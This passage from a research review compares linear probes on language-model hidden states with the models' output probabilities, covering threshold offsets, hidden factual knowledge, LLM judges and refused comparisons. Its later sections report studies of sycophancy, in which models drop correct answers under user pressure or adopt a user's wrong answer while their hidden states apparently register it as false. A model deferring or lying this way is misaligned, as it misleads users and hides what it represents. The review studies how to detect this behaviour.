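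The 8B model did poorly in free text because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, which the researchers scored as errors, and not because of its threshold. The probe's remaining advantage of 0.008 on this model is only just statistically distinguishable from zero. The probe could still correct some mistakes, since it gave the right answer on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

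The algebra shows that a misplaced threshold can lower accuracy, but a badly worded prompt could also damage the ranking. To find out which happens, Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with different phrasings, answer labels and option orders. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the models performed at chance however good their ranking was. Within each model, the margin's AUROC, which measures the ranking, varied only one-eighth to one-half as much as accuracy, so the prompt changes mostly moved the threshold.

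Adding worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect. With four examples, the 0.6B model's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 81.4%, almost exactly what the fitted cut-off achieved. The order of the margins stayed mostly the same. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning probably adds new computation.

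Training that rewards agreeable answers does not fully explain the offset, because the version of the 0.6B model without that training had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The corresponding 4B version had almost no offset. A cut-off also has to suit the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off on one phrasing, it gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. A standard correction, which estimates the offset from prompts with placeholder content, reached only 55.9%.

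It is less clear how much of this concerns logic. A probe that saw only the candidate conclusion, without the premises, still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds implausible on its own. The best evidence that the hidden states reflect the premises comes from conclusions with two roles swapped but the same words. For these, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

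### Where moving the threshold does not help

The same experiment included 30 combinations with arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. The ranking often reversed in the larger models. With one option order, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked conclusions that did not follow above those that did. Changing the cut-off cannot fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed near 50% after calibration. Flipping the margin's sign would fix it, but labelled examples would be needed to show that the sign was wrong.

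*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) suggests how this could happen. The study fitted probes to predict the winning option in four-way science questions, then shuffled the letters attached to the options. Just after the last option, a probe on the middle layers could identify the winner's position in the list but not its letter. Close to the answer, a probe on the late layers could identify the letter but not the position. The models seem to pick an option first and attach a letter to it later. If the second step goes wrong, a correct verdict produces the wrong letter, which would look exactly like the reversal. This explanation is an inference from one task to another, though, and the two studies used different labels and questions.

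A second task tested whether the diagnosis would show a gap where none existed. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to classify a given final position as right or wrong. Villuri and colleagues took the wrong positions from the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is right. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six steps, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, a result close to the absent case.

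The results for shorter paths go against the study's main finding. With two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, those figures imply maximum accuracies of about 56% and 65%. Most of what the probe could decode was therefore missing from the margin, and moving the threshold would have recovered little of it. Most of the gap on Villuri and colleagues' logic task was already in the output, but their maze results show that this doesn't hold for every task.

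They also examined the more common experiment in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probe. When two frontier language models judged correctness strictly, the features reached an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model's answers, against 0.818 for the probe. Failed answers tended to be fragments, which are easy to spot without hidden states. Judging correctness by keywords worsened the problem, because it counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under strict judging, and rewarded surface features that a probe could then detect. The hidden states may still contain information beyond the visible text in this setting, but a successful probe is not evidence that they do.

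All of these results come from models of up to 8 billion parameters answering artificial questions in English. The experiments did not include natural questions with disputed or noisy labels, where the order of the three measures might differ.

### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

In 2023, Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements between a model and a probe into three types. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In deception, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, though they did not mean the term to imply intention. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe are each more accurate on a different subset of the questions.

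Heterogeneity has a testable consequence, which is that a mixture should beat both of its parts. Liu and colleagues averaged the two probabilities with a weight λ chosen on separate examples:

P(answer) = λ P_probe(answer) + (1 − λ) P_model(answer)

In four of six combinations of model and dataset, the mixture was more accurate than the probe alone. The clearest improvement was on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, where GPT-J scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the mixture 90.5%. The model's output therefore contained useful information that the probe had missed, even though the gap is usually described as information that the hidden states have and the output lacks.

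Sorting cases by confidence can't distinguish a misplaced threshold from a deeper problem. The 0.6B logic model would look highly deceptive under this scheme because it confidently answered YES to invalid conclusions that a probe rejected, yet adjusting the threshold removed most of the problem. The same could be true of CREAK, the only dataset with many such cases. GPT-J's accuracy there was 50.4%, close to what a model gets by always giving the same answer on a balanced dataset. Accuracy doesn't measure how well the model's probabilities ranked the claims, so a different threshold might have recovered part of the difference. The team also suspected that better prompts would change the CREAK results substantially.

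The probes' advantage also comes partly from their labelled training examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers too, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

### Larger gaps on factual questions

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a gap between what models encode and what they express. For each question, it measured K, the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer had the higher score. Adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap.

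Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if it had not come up. Their correctness probe scored each answer from the hidden state after the question and answer. They compared it with three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model writes "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(True), which is close to a logit margin, was the best of the three output scores in every setting.

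The probe beat even P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980, and ranked five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly. However, its highest score was only 0.465, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have classified every answer as wrong, including the two correct ones.

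In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe was probably not just reproducing the model's output probabilities, since those were tiny for such answers. In practice, however, the probe can't select an answer that the model never samples. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable sample gave 22.3%. If the true answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

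Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with something very like the margin and still found a substantial gap. However, the comparison favoured the probe because they fitted it on 2,000 labelled examples from the same four kinds of question, whereas P(True) used no such training data. That training may account for some of the 40% gap, and a better-worded question about correctness might also have narrowed it. Even so, this is the strongest evidence discussed here that a linear probe can find factual information that is not reflected in output probabilities.

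Open answers also lack a single threshold. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, split each final hidden state into the average over all prompts and a remainder specific to the prompt, h = h̄ + Δh. The difference in score between the correct first token and its strongest rival then has two parts:

(w_correct − w_rival) · h̄ + (w_correct − w_rival) · Δh

The first part acts as a bias between two tokens that persists from prompt to prompt. In eight models, it favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and it tended to favour common tokens. Removing the direction associated with word frequency recovered the correct first token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, which suggests that a general preference for common words doesn't explain most of the errors. Raising the correct token's score to a level typical of successful answers recovered the first token in 83% to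 92% of failures, but that edit requires knowing the answer in advance, and most of the full answers were still wrong. A correction that works for YES and NO therefore can't simply be applied to questions with thousands of possible answers.

### Separate probes for the right answer and the chosen one

Another way to measure the gap is to fit two probes to the same hidden states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) fits a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model chose. A large difference between the probes means the correct answer and the chosen answer are both decodable, but along different directions.

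The knowledge probe's advantage over the model varied widely by subject. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 20 to 21 percentage points higher than the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On BBQ-Age, which tests for stereotypes about age, it scored 9 points higher in Qwen and 29 in Llama. On reasoning tests, it scored 2.5 to 5.5 points higher. On most tests of factual knowledge, the probe and the model were within half a point of each other. Gekhman and colleagues did find gaps in factual knowledge, but their questions about spouses and record labels did not show the model the right answer, as multiple-choice questions do.

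Park and colleagues compared the probe with the model's unadjusted choices and option probabilities. None of the methods in their main comparison simply recentres the option scores, so threshold errors could account for part of the gap. This is especially plausible for BBQ, where the correct answer to many questions is "undetermined" because the text doesn't settle them. The model chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, compared with 38% to 51% for the knowledge probe. Adding a fixed bonus to its score might close much of the gap, and would require only the output probabilities.

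They also made the smallest edit to each hidden state that would make the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. The edit aligns both the directions and the offsets of the two probes, so we can't tell whether the directions or the offsets mattered more. When Qwen wrote free answers to TruthfulQA questions instead, its score rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

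The size of the gap also depends on which output score the probe is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers over just fifty questions. The resulting direction outperformed the models' output probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on two factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But those were the probabilities of each answer's text given only the question, and P(True) outperformed this kind of score in every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tested. By October 2026 Armstrong and colleagues had retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that they no longer see the advantage as general.

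TruthfulQA stands out in both of these multiple-choice studies. One explanation is that models repeat misconceptions that their hidden states mark as false. Another is that the probe learns from the labels what sort of answer this benchmark rewards, which is information the model doesn't have. In the small models that Armstrong and colleagues examined, the TruthfulQA direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions for factual questions in two of three cases. A direction fitted on factual questions also failed on TruthfulQA, although a general truth signal should transfer better between the two.

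*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used paired probes on free-text responses. Seven models worked on maths problems, some of them unsolvable because a condition was missing or contradicted another. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the verbalisation probe predicted whether the response treated it as solvable. The verbalisation probe had the higher AUROC in every model, ranging from 0.83 to 0.94, against 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probe.

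The two directions were between 50 and 75 degrees apart, which Xiros and colleagues interpret as separate representations of knowing and saying. Angles near 50 degrees are weak evidence for this, because Gilg and colleagues found an angle of about 45 degrees between two fits of the same choice probe with different training tasks. The effect of prompts is more persuasive. When the prompt included a warning that a problem might be unsolvable, only the verbalisation probe's prediction changed in 19% to 55% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's changed in 7% to 18%. However, Xiros and colleagues did not compare either probe with the output probabilities, so their results can't show whether detecting the knowledge required hidden states.

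### The last layer and earlier ones

The margin depends only on the final hidden state, and the forced answer depends only on the margin, so each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any. A middle-layer state at the last token can contain either more or less information about the answer than the final state at that token, because the final state also draws on states at every earlier position.

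Information about correctness usually becomes decodable around the middle of the network. In the 0.6B logic model, probes stayed at or below an AUROC of 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. Xiros and colleagues found that probe performance peaked in the middle to late layers, then plateaued or declined slightly. Armstrong and colleagues' best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through the network. Liu and colleagues, working with older models, found no substantial differences between layers.

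The model's own choice tends to become decodable later and more abruptly than its knowledge. In Llama on TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues found that the knowledge probe's accuracy rose steadily, while the prediction probe's lagged in the earlier layers and then rose sharply. A gap at a middle layer can therefore appear because the model hasn't yet settled on an answer. Timing doesn't fully explain the gap in this case, because the knowledge probe stayed accurate in the higher layers, and Park and colleagues used only layers where the prediction probe was more than 85% accurate.

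Token position also complicates the comparison. The results of Wong and colleagues suggest that a probe placed at the end of the options may detect the chosen content, while one placed just before the answer may detect the chosen letter. For the 0.6B model, Villuri and colleagues placed their probe on the answer itself, one token after the position where the margin was measured. That would normally be a serious flaw, but this model always answered YES, so the answer token carried no information. For the 4B and 8B models, they used the last token of the prompt.

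A cleaner comparison would add a second probe at the final layer, on the same token as the margin. Its advantage over the margin would measure how much is missed by reading that layer only along the answer direction. Any further advantage of a middle-layer probe would measure how much is no longer linearly decodable at the final layer. Most of the studies above report only the middle-layer probe's total advantage over the margin, which combines the two.

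"Tip of the tongue" studies can also overstate how much information later layers lose. Ruscio and Thompson call a failed answer readable if, somewhere in the middle layers, its first token scores higher than up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same type. With a trained probe, 27% to 31% of failures were readable, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe with random labels. But to be selected at the end, the token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. That test is much harder, and a token could fail it even if no information was lost.

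They also report an easy software mistake. Common implementations return the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, so normalising it again distorts every result at the final layer. With this error, the top token from the reconstructed scores matched the model's own in only 16% to 88% of cases, instead of 96% to 100%. An earlier version of their paper contained the error and described a difference between model families that disappeared once they corrected it. Anyone comparing a probe with the margin should first check that the computed margins reproduce the model's actual answers.

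### Swapping output weights between training checkpoints

A model's output weights can lag behind its hidden states during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model at training step 1,000 scores "is" higher than "are". Multiplying the same hidden state by the output weights from the end of training reverses the order.

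Between two checkpoints, a token's logit ℓ = h · w changes by

Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state h, the second from the change in the output weights, and the third from both changing together. Keeping h fixed and swapping in another checkpoint's output weights isolates the second term. A probe on h then shows whether the hidden state contains the information.

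In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a probe could identify almost perfectly by step 512 whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Verb choice was still at chance with the model's own output weights, and also with the best set of weights from any intermediate checkpoint. This is a clear example of a concealed case because the hidden state separated singular from plural, but along a direction that was not yet aligned with the difference between the two verbs' output weights.

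Swapping output weights can help at other stages. With the final output weights, accuracy on Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 rose from 80.0% to 92.5%. When He and colleagues rotated the final weights as a block to match the step-1,000 weights as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depended on how the final weights as a whole were oriented towards the hidden states, not on how the weights of different tokens relate to each other. On ordinary text, however, output weights from a later checkpoint improved next-word prediction at steps 256 and 512 even after rotation.

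To test whether slow learning of the output weights causes the lag, He and colleagues trained small models from scratch and varied only the learning rate of those weights. Lower rates produced a larger early gap between a probe and the model's output. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the run at a quarter of the normal rate, and by step 1,024 in the other runs. The models ended up with nearly the same overall performance. This is direct evidence that slow learning of the output weights can cause a gap between probe and output.

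In Pythia, the output weights reorganise most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. After that, each checkpoint's hidden states work best with its own output weights or those of a neighbouring checkpoint, and on several tasks the model's answers catch up with the probe. Late-developing output weights are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps that Gekhman et al. and Park et al. found in fully trained models.

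## What have probes found where models decline, misjudge or defer?

A model's output is especially hard to interpret when the model declines to answer, picks the worse of two texts, or repeats the user's view. Researchers have probed all three situations, but a gap between output and internal preference means something different in each. When a model refuses, there is no answer to compare with the probe's result. When it judges two texts, whether it chose wrongly depends on a standard, usually that of human raters. When it agrees with a user, it might have given the same answer without knowing the user's view.

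### Declining to compare countries and religions

Chat models often refuse to say which of two nationalities or religions is "more positive". Tang and colleagues looked for a preference in the models' hidden states. They fitted their Bradley-Terry probe, which scores each word and compares the two scores, on harmless comparisons, then applied it, unchanged, to the kind of comparison that models decline.

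The harmless comparisons came from 50 moral and 50 immoral actions, 150 positive and 150 negative emotions, and 500 pairs of whole numbers. The prompt included an instruction not to be prejudiced and a question about which of two words, shown in random order, is more positive. The thirteen models had 6 to 70 billion parameters and included versions of LLaMA 2, CodeLLaMA, Mistral and GPT-J, all now several generations old.

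Tang and colleagues mainly compared the probe with an older association test, which checks whether a word's vector lies closer to a list of positive words or a list of negative ones. On held-out words, the probe's average accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher, which cut the error rate by 27%. Layers between 30% and 60% of the way through the network did best, with 95% accuracy against 84% for the rest, so the team used the middle layer from then on. They also fitted the probe on one kind of harmless comparison, such as emotions, and tested it on another, such as numbers. The bias study depends on this kind of transfer, where the probe was only slightly better, with 93% accuracy against 91% for the older test.

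For the sensitive comparisons, the study reports a win rate, the share of pairs in which the probe scores a member of one group above a member of the other. A win rate of 50% would be neutral.

| Comparison | Models with a win rate above 50% | Win rate in Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Western over Eastern countries | 11 of 13 | 59.7% |
| European over African countries | 10 of 13 | 65.6% |
| Left-wing over right-wing ideologies | 12 of 13 | 59.6% |
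| Libertarian over authoritarian ideologies | 13 of 13 | 60.1% |

Among religions, Christianity had the highest win rate in seven models, Judaism in six and Islam in none. (The paper's discussion reverses the result for Africa and Europe, but its table and abstract agree with each other.)

It's doubtful that these numbers show preferences. The probe reads the hidden state at the word itself, and that state reflects the contexts in which the word usually appears. "Ethiopia" could resemble "panic" more than "Italy" does because English-language news about Ethiopia often concerns war or famine. A model can carry that association without favouring Italy in any decision. Tang and colleagues describe their finding as implicit association, and some of their explanations also rely on word associations. Most of the models scored job titles with "female" above the same titles with "male", and Tang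 and colleagues think this may come from media stereotypes that link women to empathy.

Two of the models, GPT-J and a version of it trained further on a far-right message board, had no training to refuse. GPT-J had one of the strongest left-wing leanings, at 71.3%, while the other version scored 44.7%. The probe's results therefore depend on the text a model has learned from, which either interpretation would predict. But the original GPT-J's score suggests that a leaning of this size can arise without a hidden preference that refusal training has suppressed.

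The statistics also make the leanings look more certain than they are. The significance test treats every pair as an independent trial, but the 7,866 East-West pairs come from only 195 countries, so a few countries with extreme scores can shift the result. Almost any direction will favour one group of words over another by some amount, so the win rates of random directions would show how much of a 10-point departure from neutral is meaningful. Also, one of the three probes behind each average was fitted on number pairs, and it isn't clear what a direction for larger numbers measures when it is applied to religions.

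When a model refuses to choose between two countries, it still assigns a probability to each country's name as the next word. Comparing these probabilities would show whether the model's leaning was already visible without a probe. Researchers would also need to find the leaning in the model's behaviour before calling it a preference. Slama and colleagues did this by showing that models' donation advice followed their rankings.

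The difficulty is smaller when probing for what a model has learned than for what it prefers. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that linear probes can often recover information that a model declines to state.

### Misjudging which of two texts is better

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models. Maiya and colleagues compared models' stated verdicts with those of probes on contrast pairs, in which the same prompt ends once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They tested 15 models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, and used human labels as the standard.

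A model that is biased towards answering "1" would score badly because its threshold is misplaced, as discussed in the previous section. Maiya and colleagues corrected for this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the probabilities, which cancels any constant bias towards one position. A bias that varies from one comparison to the next could still lower the models' scores.

On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, probes trained with and without labels both reached an F1 score of about 0.8 and beat the model's stated verdicts. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.0. Human judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time on this dataset, so the probes probably had little room to improve.

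On six other datasets, probes fitted without labels beat the stated verdicts in every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a family, the probe on a small model nearly always beat the verdicts of much larger models. Probes fitted on 5,000 labelled examples did better still, and also beat versions of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on the same number of examples, so access to labels doesn't fully explain their advantage. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning beat the probe on two of three datasets.

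The transfer results are more informative about what the probes detect. For Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues fitted a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other five:

| Test dataset | Task | F1, probes fitted with labels | F1, probes fitted without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | Better news summary | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | Better news summary | 0.58–0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | Better short story | 0.59–0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
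| ROCStories | More sensible story ending | 0.71–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | More sensible answer about a passage | 0.67–0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS | Order of events | 0.62–0.77 | 0.78 |

The labelled probes fitted on ROCStories or MCTACO, which have clear right answers, scored 0.71 to 0.78 on the summary and story datasets. Those fitted on one of the summary or story datasets scored only 0.62 to 0.67 on the other two. Surprisingly, a probe that had learned to pick sensible story endings was better at judging news summaries than one fitted on other news summaries. This is probably because qualities such as coherence, empathy and surprise are partly a matter of taste, and the probes fitted on them learned the taste of particular raters. When a labelled probe and a model disagree about such a quality, the disagreement may therefore be a difference in taste rather than a mistake by the model.

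The unlabelled probes, by contrast, got almost the same score whichever dataset they came from. Their directions were similar, with most cosine similarities above 0.7 (ignoring sign), while the labelled directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. The unlabelled probes seem to detect a single signal that doesn't depend on the task.

The probe reads the hidden state at the token "1" or "2", after the verdict is already in the prompt, so that signal may not be the model's evaluation of the texts. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this state may encode how strongly the model believes a statement already written, which could differ from what the model uses to choose a verdict. A model might well recognise a wrong verdict more reliably than it produces a right one. If so, asking it whether a proposed verdict is correct, as Gekhman and colleagues did with P(True), might close much of the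 gap without access to hidden states.

An experiment on five of the models supports this explanation. Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer and asked for verdicts again. F1 on MT-Bench changed by 0.03 or less. The models evidently didn't need that direction to reach their verdicts, although other directions could carry the same information.

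The probes were also more robust than the model's stated verdicts to texts designed to mislead. With Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary examples from LLMBar, a test of whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction, and applied them to its adversarial examples. Both the probes and the stated verdicts did worse on these, but the probes' performance dropped less in all but one category.

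### What counts as deferring

Sycophancy often means any excessive agreement with a user. For a probe study, a narrower definition is more useful: the answer changes because the user stated a view. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, measure this by asking each question with and without the user's opinion. Let m be the logit margin of the answer the user favours over the alternative. The effect of the opinion, which they call the belief push, is

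Δ = m_with − m_without

If the margin is −1.5 without the opinion and 0.5 with it, the push is 2.0 and the answer flips to the user's. If the margin is 3.0 both with and without it, the model agrees with the user but hasn't deferred. If the margin goes from −1.5 to −0.2, the model has moved towards the user without changing its answer, which a count of changed answers would miss.

Hassani and colleagues built 8,234 such pairs and tested three models. The push was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones. They also computed a direction by averaging the difference between hidden states with and without the opinion, keeping the supplied answer the same. This direction captures the presence of an opinion in the prompt. A model could score highly on it without following that opinion, so the direction alone can't identify deference.

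### Probes that read the reply

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon correct answers. After each answer to a TruthfulQA question, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. Gemma-3-4B then changed 40.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-3B changed 51.7%.

Genadi and colleagues' probes predicted whether the model had deferred, with accuracy reaching 99.6% at layer 15 in Gemma. They also probed individual attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, and found the signal in a few heads in the middle layers.

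An accuracy of 99.6% is suspiciously high, and the probes may be detecting a concession that anyone could read in the text. In the paper's illustration of the two classes, the conversations are identical until the model's second reply, so a probe could only distinguish them by that reply. When the model gives way, the reply tends to open with an apology. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes also put much of their attention on the user's disagreement and the model's apologetic phrases.

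In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) asked whether a model represents deferring on a fact and deferring on an opinion in the same way. They also measured how much the text alone reveals. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view and the assistant takes a more neutral position. In both, the user then objects with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study writes the next reply. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample.

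Baez and colleagues fitted probes to the hidden state at the end of that reply, using 500 examples of giving way and 500 of holding firm for each kind of conversation. As a control, they fitted a classifier to the words of the replies. The AUROCs were:

| Fitted on | Gemma-3-12B, factual | Gemma-3-12B, opinion | Llama-3.1-8B, factual | Llama-3.1-8B, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual examples | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
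| Opinion examples | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Words only, same kind | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The factual probe's performance fell by 0.07 in Gemma and 0.30 in Llama when it was applied to opinions. The opinion probe's performance fell by 0.06 and 0.22 when it was applied to facts. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents deference on facts and deference on opinions in much the same way, while Llama represents them more separately.

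The result for Gemma is hard to interpret because a control classifier that uses only the words scores within 0.02 of the probe. Gemma may just use the same phrases when it gives way on facts and on opinions. Fitting the word classifier on factual replies and testing it on opinion replies would show how much of the transfer comes from those phrases. In Llama, the probes beat the word classifier by 0.03 to 0.08, which is better evidence that they detect information beyond the text, though still a modest amount.

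Calling these replies changes of mind is also problematic. GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first turn, so a model that gives way is abandoning a position it never took itself. The study also did not test what the model would have said without the objection.

### Truth probes fail when a model defers

If a model internally represents the right answer while agreeing with a user's wrong one, a probe for truth might detect it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and maths questions with no opinion in the prompt and treated its answers as its true beliefs. Then they asked again, adding a biography of a user who claims expertise and suggests an answer. In the cases they call sycophantic lying, the user suggests a different answer and the model adopts it. In the matching honest cases, the same user suggests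 the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell the cases apart by detecting agreement.

The truth probes were fitted on five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes fitted on one kind transferred well to the others, but on sycophantic lying their AUROC was only about 0.55, close to chance. A probe fitted on the sycophancy examples scored above 0.95, and a single probe fitted on all the datasets did well on all of them.

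Ying and colleagues argue from this that a failure to transfer doesn't prove that a shared direction is missing, since the probe may not have found it. They found five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across every kind of data. They think models have truth directions that vary in how general they are, and that a probe's training data determine which mixture it picks up. The results of Baez and colleagues are consistent with this view, because a probe fitted on both kinds of deference did well on both, even in Llama, where transfer was poor.

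They also offer a better way to compare two probes than the usual cosine similarity. With w_A and w_B for the two directions and Σ for the covariance matrix of the test data, their measure is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

The modified cosine, which is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer performance, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is to be expected, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a near-perfect probe will also classify well. Genadi and colleagues found an average ordinary cosine of −0.22 between their sycophancy directions and an earlier truthfulness direction, and took this as a sign of largely separate mechanisms, but a low cosine by itself is weak evidence for that.

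Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to increase the separation. Ying and colleagues fitted new truth probes to the base and chat versions of the same models. On sycophantic lying, the probes reached 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. However, the evidence is a correlation, and it depends on how the probes were fitted. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

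Poor transfer could also mean that the user had persuaded the model. The users claim doctorates and long experience, and the 70B model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, mostly where it was initially less confident. If it took the expert's opinion as evidence and changed its belief, it may no longer represent the new answer as false, and a truth probe that detects no falsehood would be working properly. The probe fitted on sycophancy shows that the hidden states still distinguish an adopted answer from one the model already held, but they might do so by encoding doubt or conflict instead of falsehood.

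The answer format could also explain some of the failure. Most of the truth probes were trained on complete statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", whereas the sycophancy replies name a letter. A probe for true statements may not work on "the best answer is (D)" even when nobody is pressuring the model. However, format alone wouldn't explain the difference between base and chat models.

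Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, concludes more confidently, from twelve open models, that a small set of attention heads carries a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model evaluates the statement alone and when a user presses it to agree. Disabling those heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed (69% to 70%). This is some evidence against the idea that users simply persuade the model. It is also compatible with the failure of the truth probes, because Ying and colleagues averaged hidden states over the whole reply, where a signal from a few heads could be hard to find. For opinions, which have no correct answer, Pandey found that the same heads write along a direction perpendicular to the one for factual statements.

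### Detecting deference is not recovering the other answer

Suppose a model would answer B on its own but answers C after the user suggests it. One kind of probe detects that the model has deferred. Another kind would score B highest, identifying the model's internally favoured answer. Detecting deference is enough to identify that answer when there are only two options, but with four it only rules out C.

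Genadi et al. and Baez et al. labelled replies by whether the model gave way, so their probes detect deference. The sycophancy probe of Ying et al. comes closer to recovering the model's original answer, because it has to distinguish that answer from one the model adopted. But it classifies only the answer given and doesn't identify the alternative.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) tried both detection and something closer to recovery in four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The conversations build emotional pressure over several turns. In one, the user says a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests a wrong answer about plate boundaries that involves tidal waves. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without pressure.

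To find where the model commits to an answer, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from before and after each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. Linear probes distinguished these anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer, with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%, where chance is 50%. Wording explains some of this accuracy, since the word "user" was ten times as common in the sycophantic sentences. But when the sentences had large effects, the probes beat classifiers that used only the text.

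Duszenko also fitted regressions to predict how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the user's suggestion at each point:

log(P(correct) / P(suggested))

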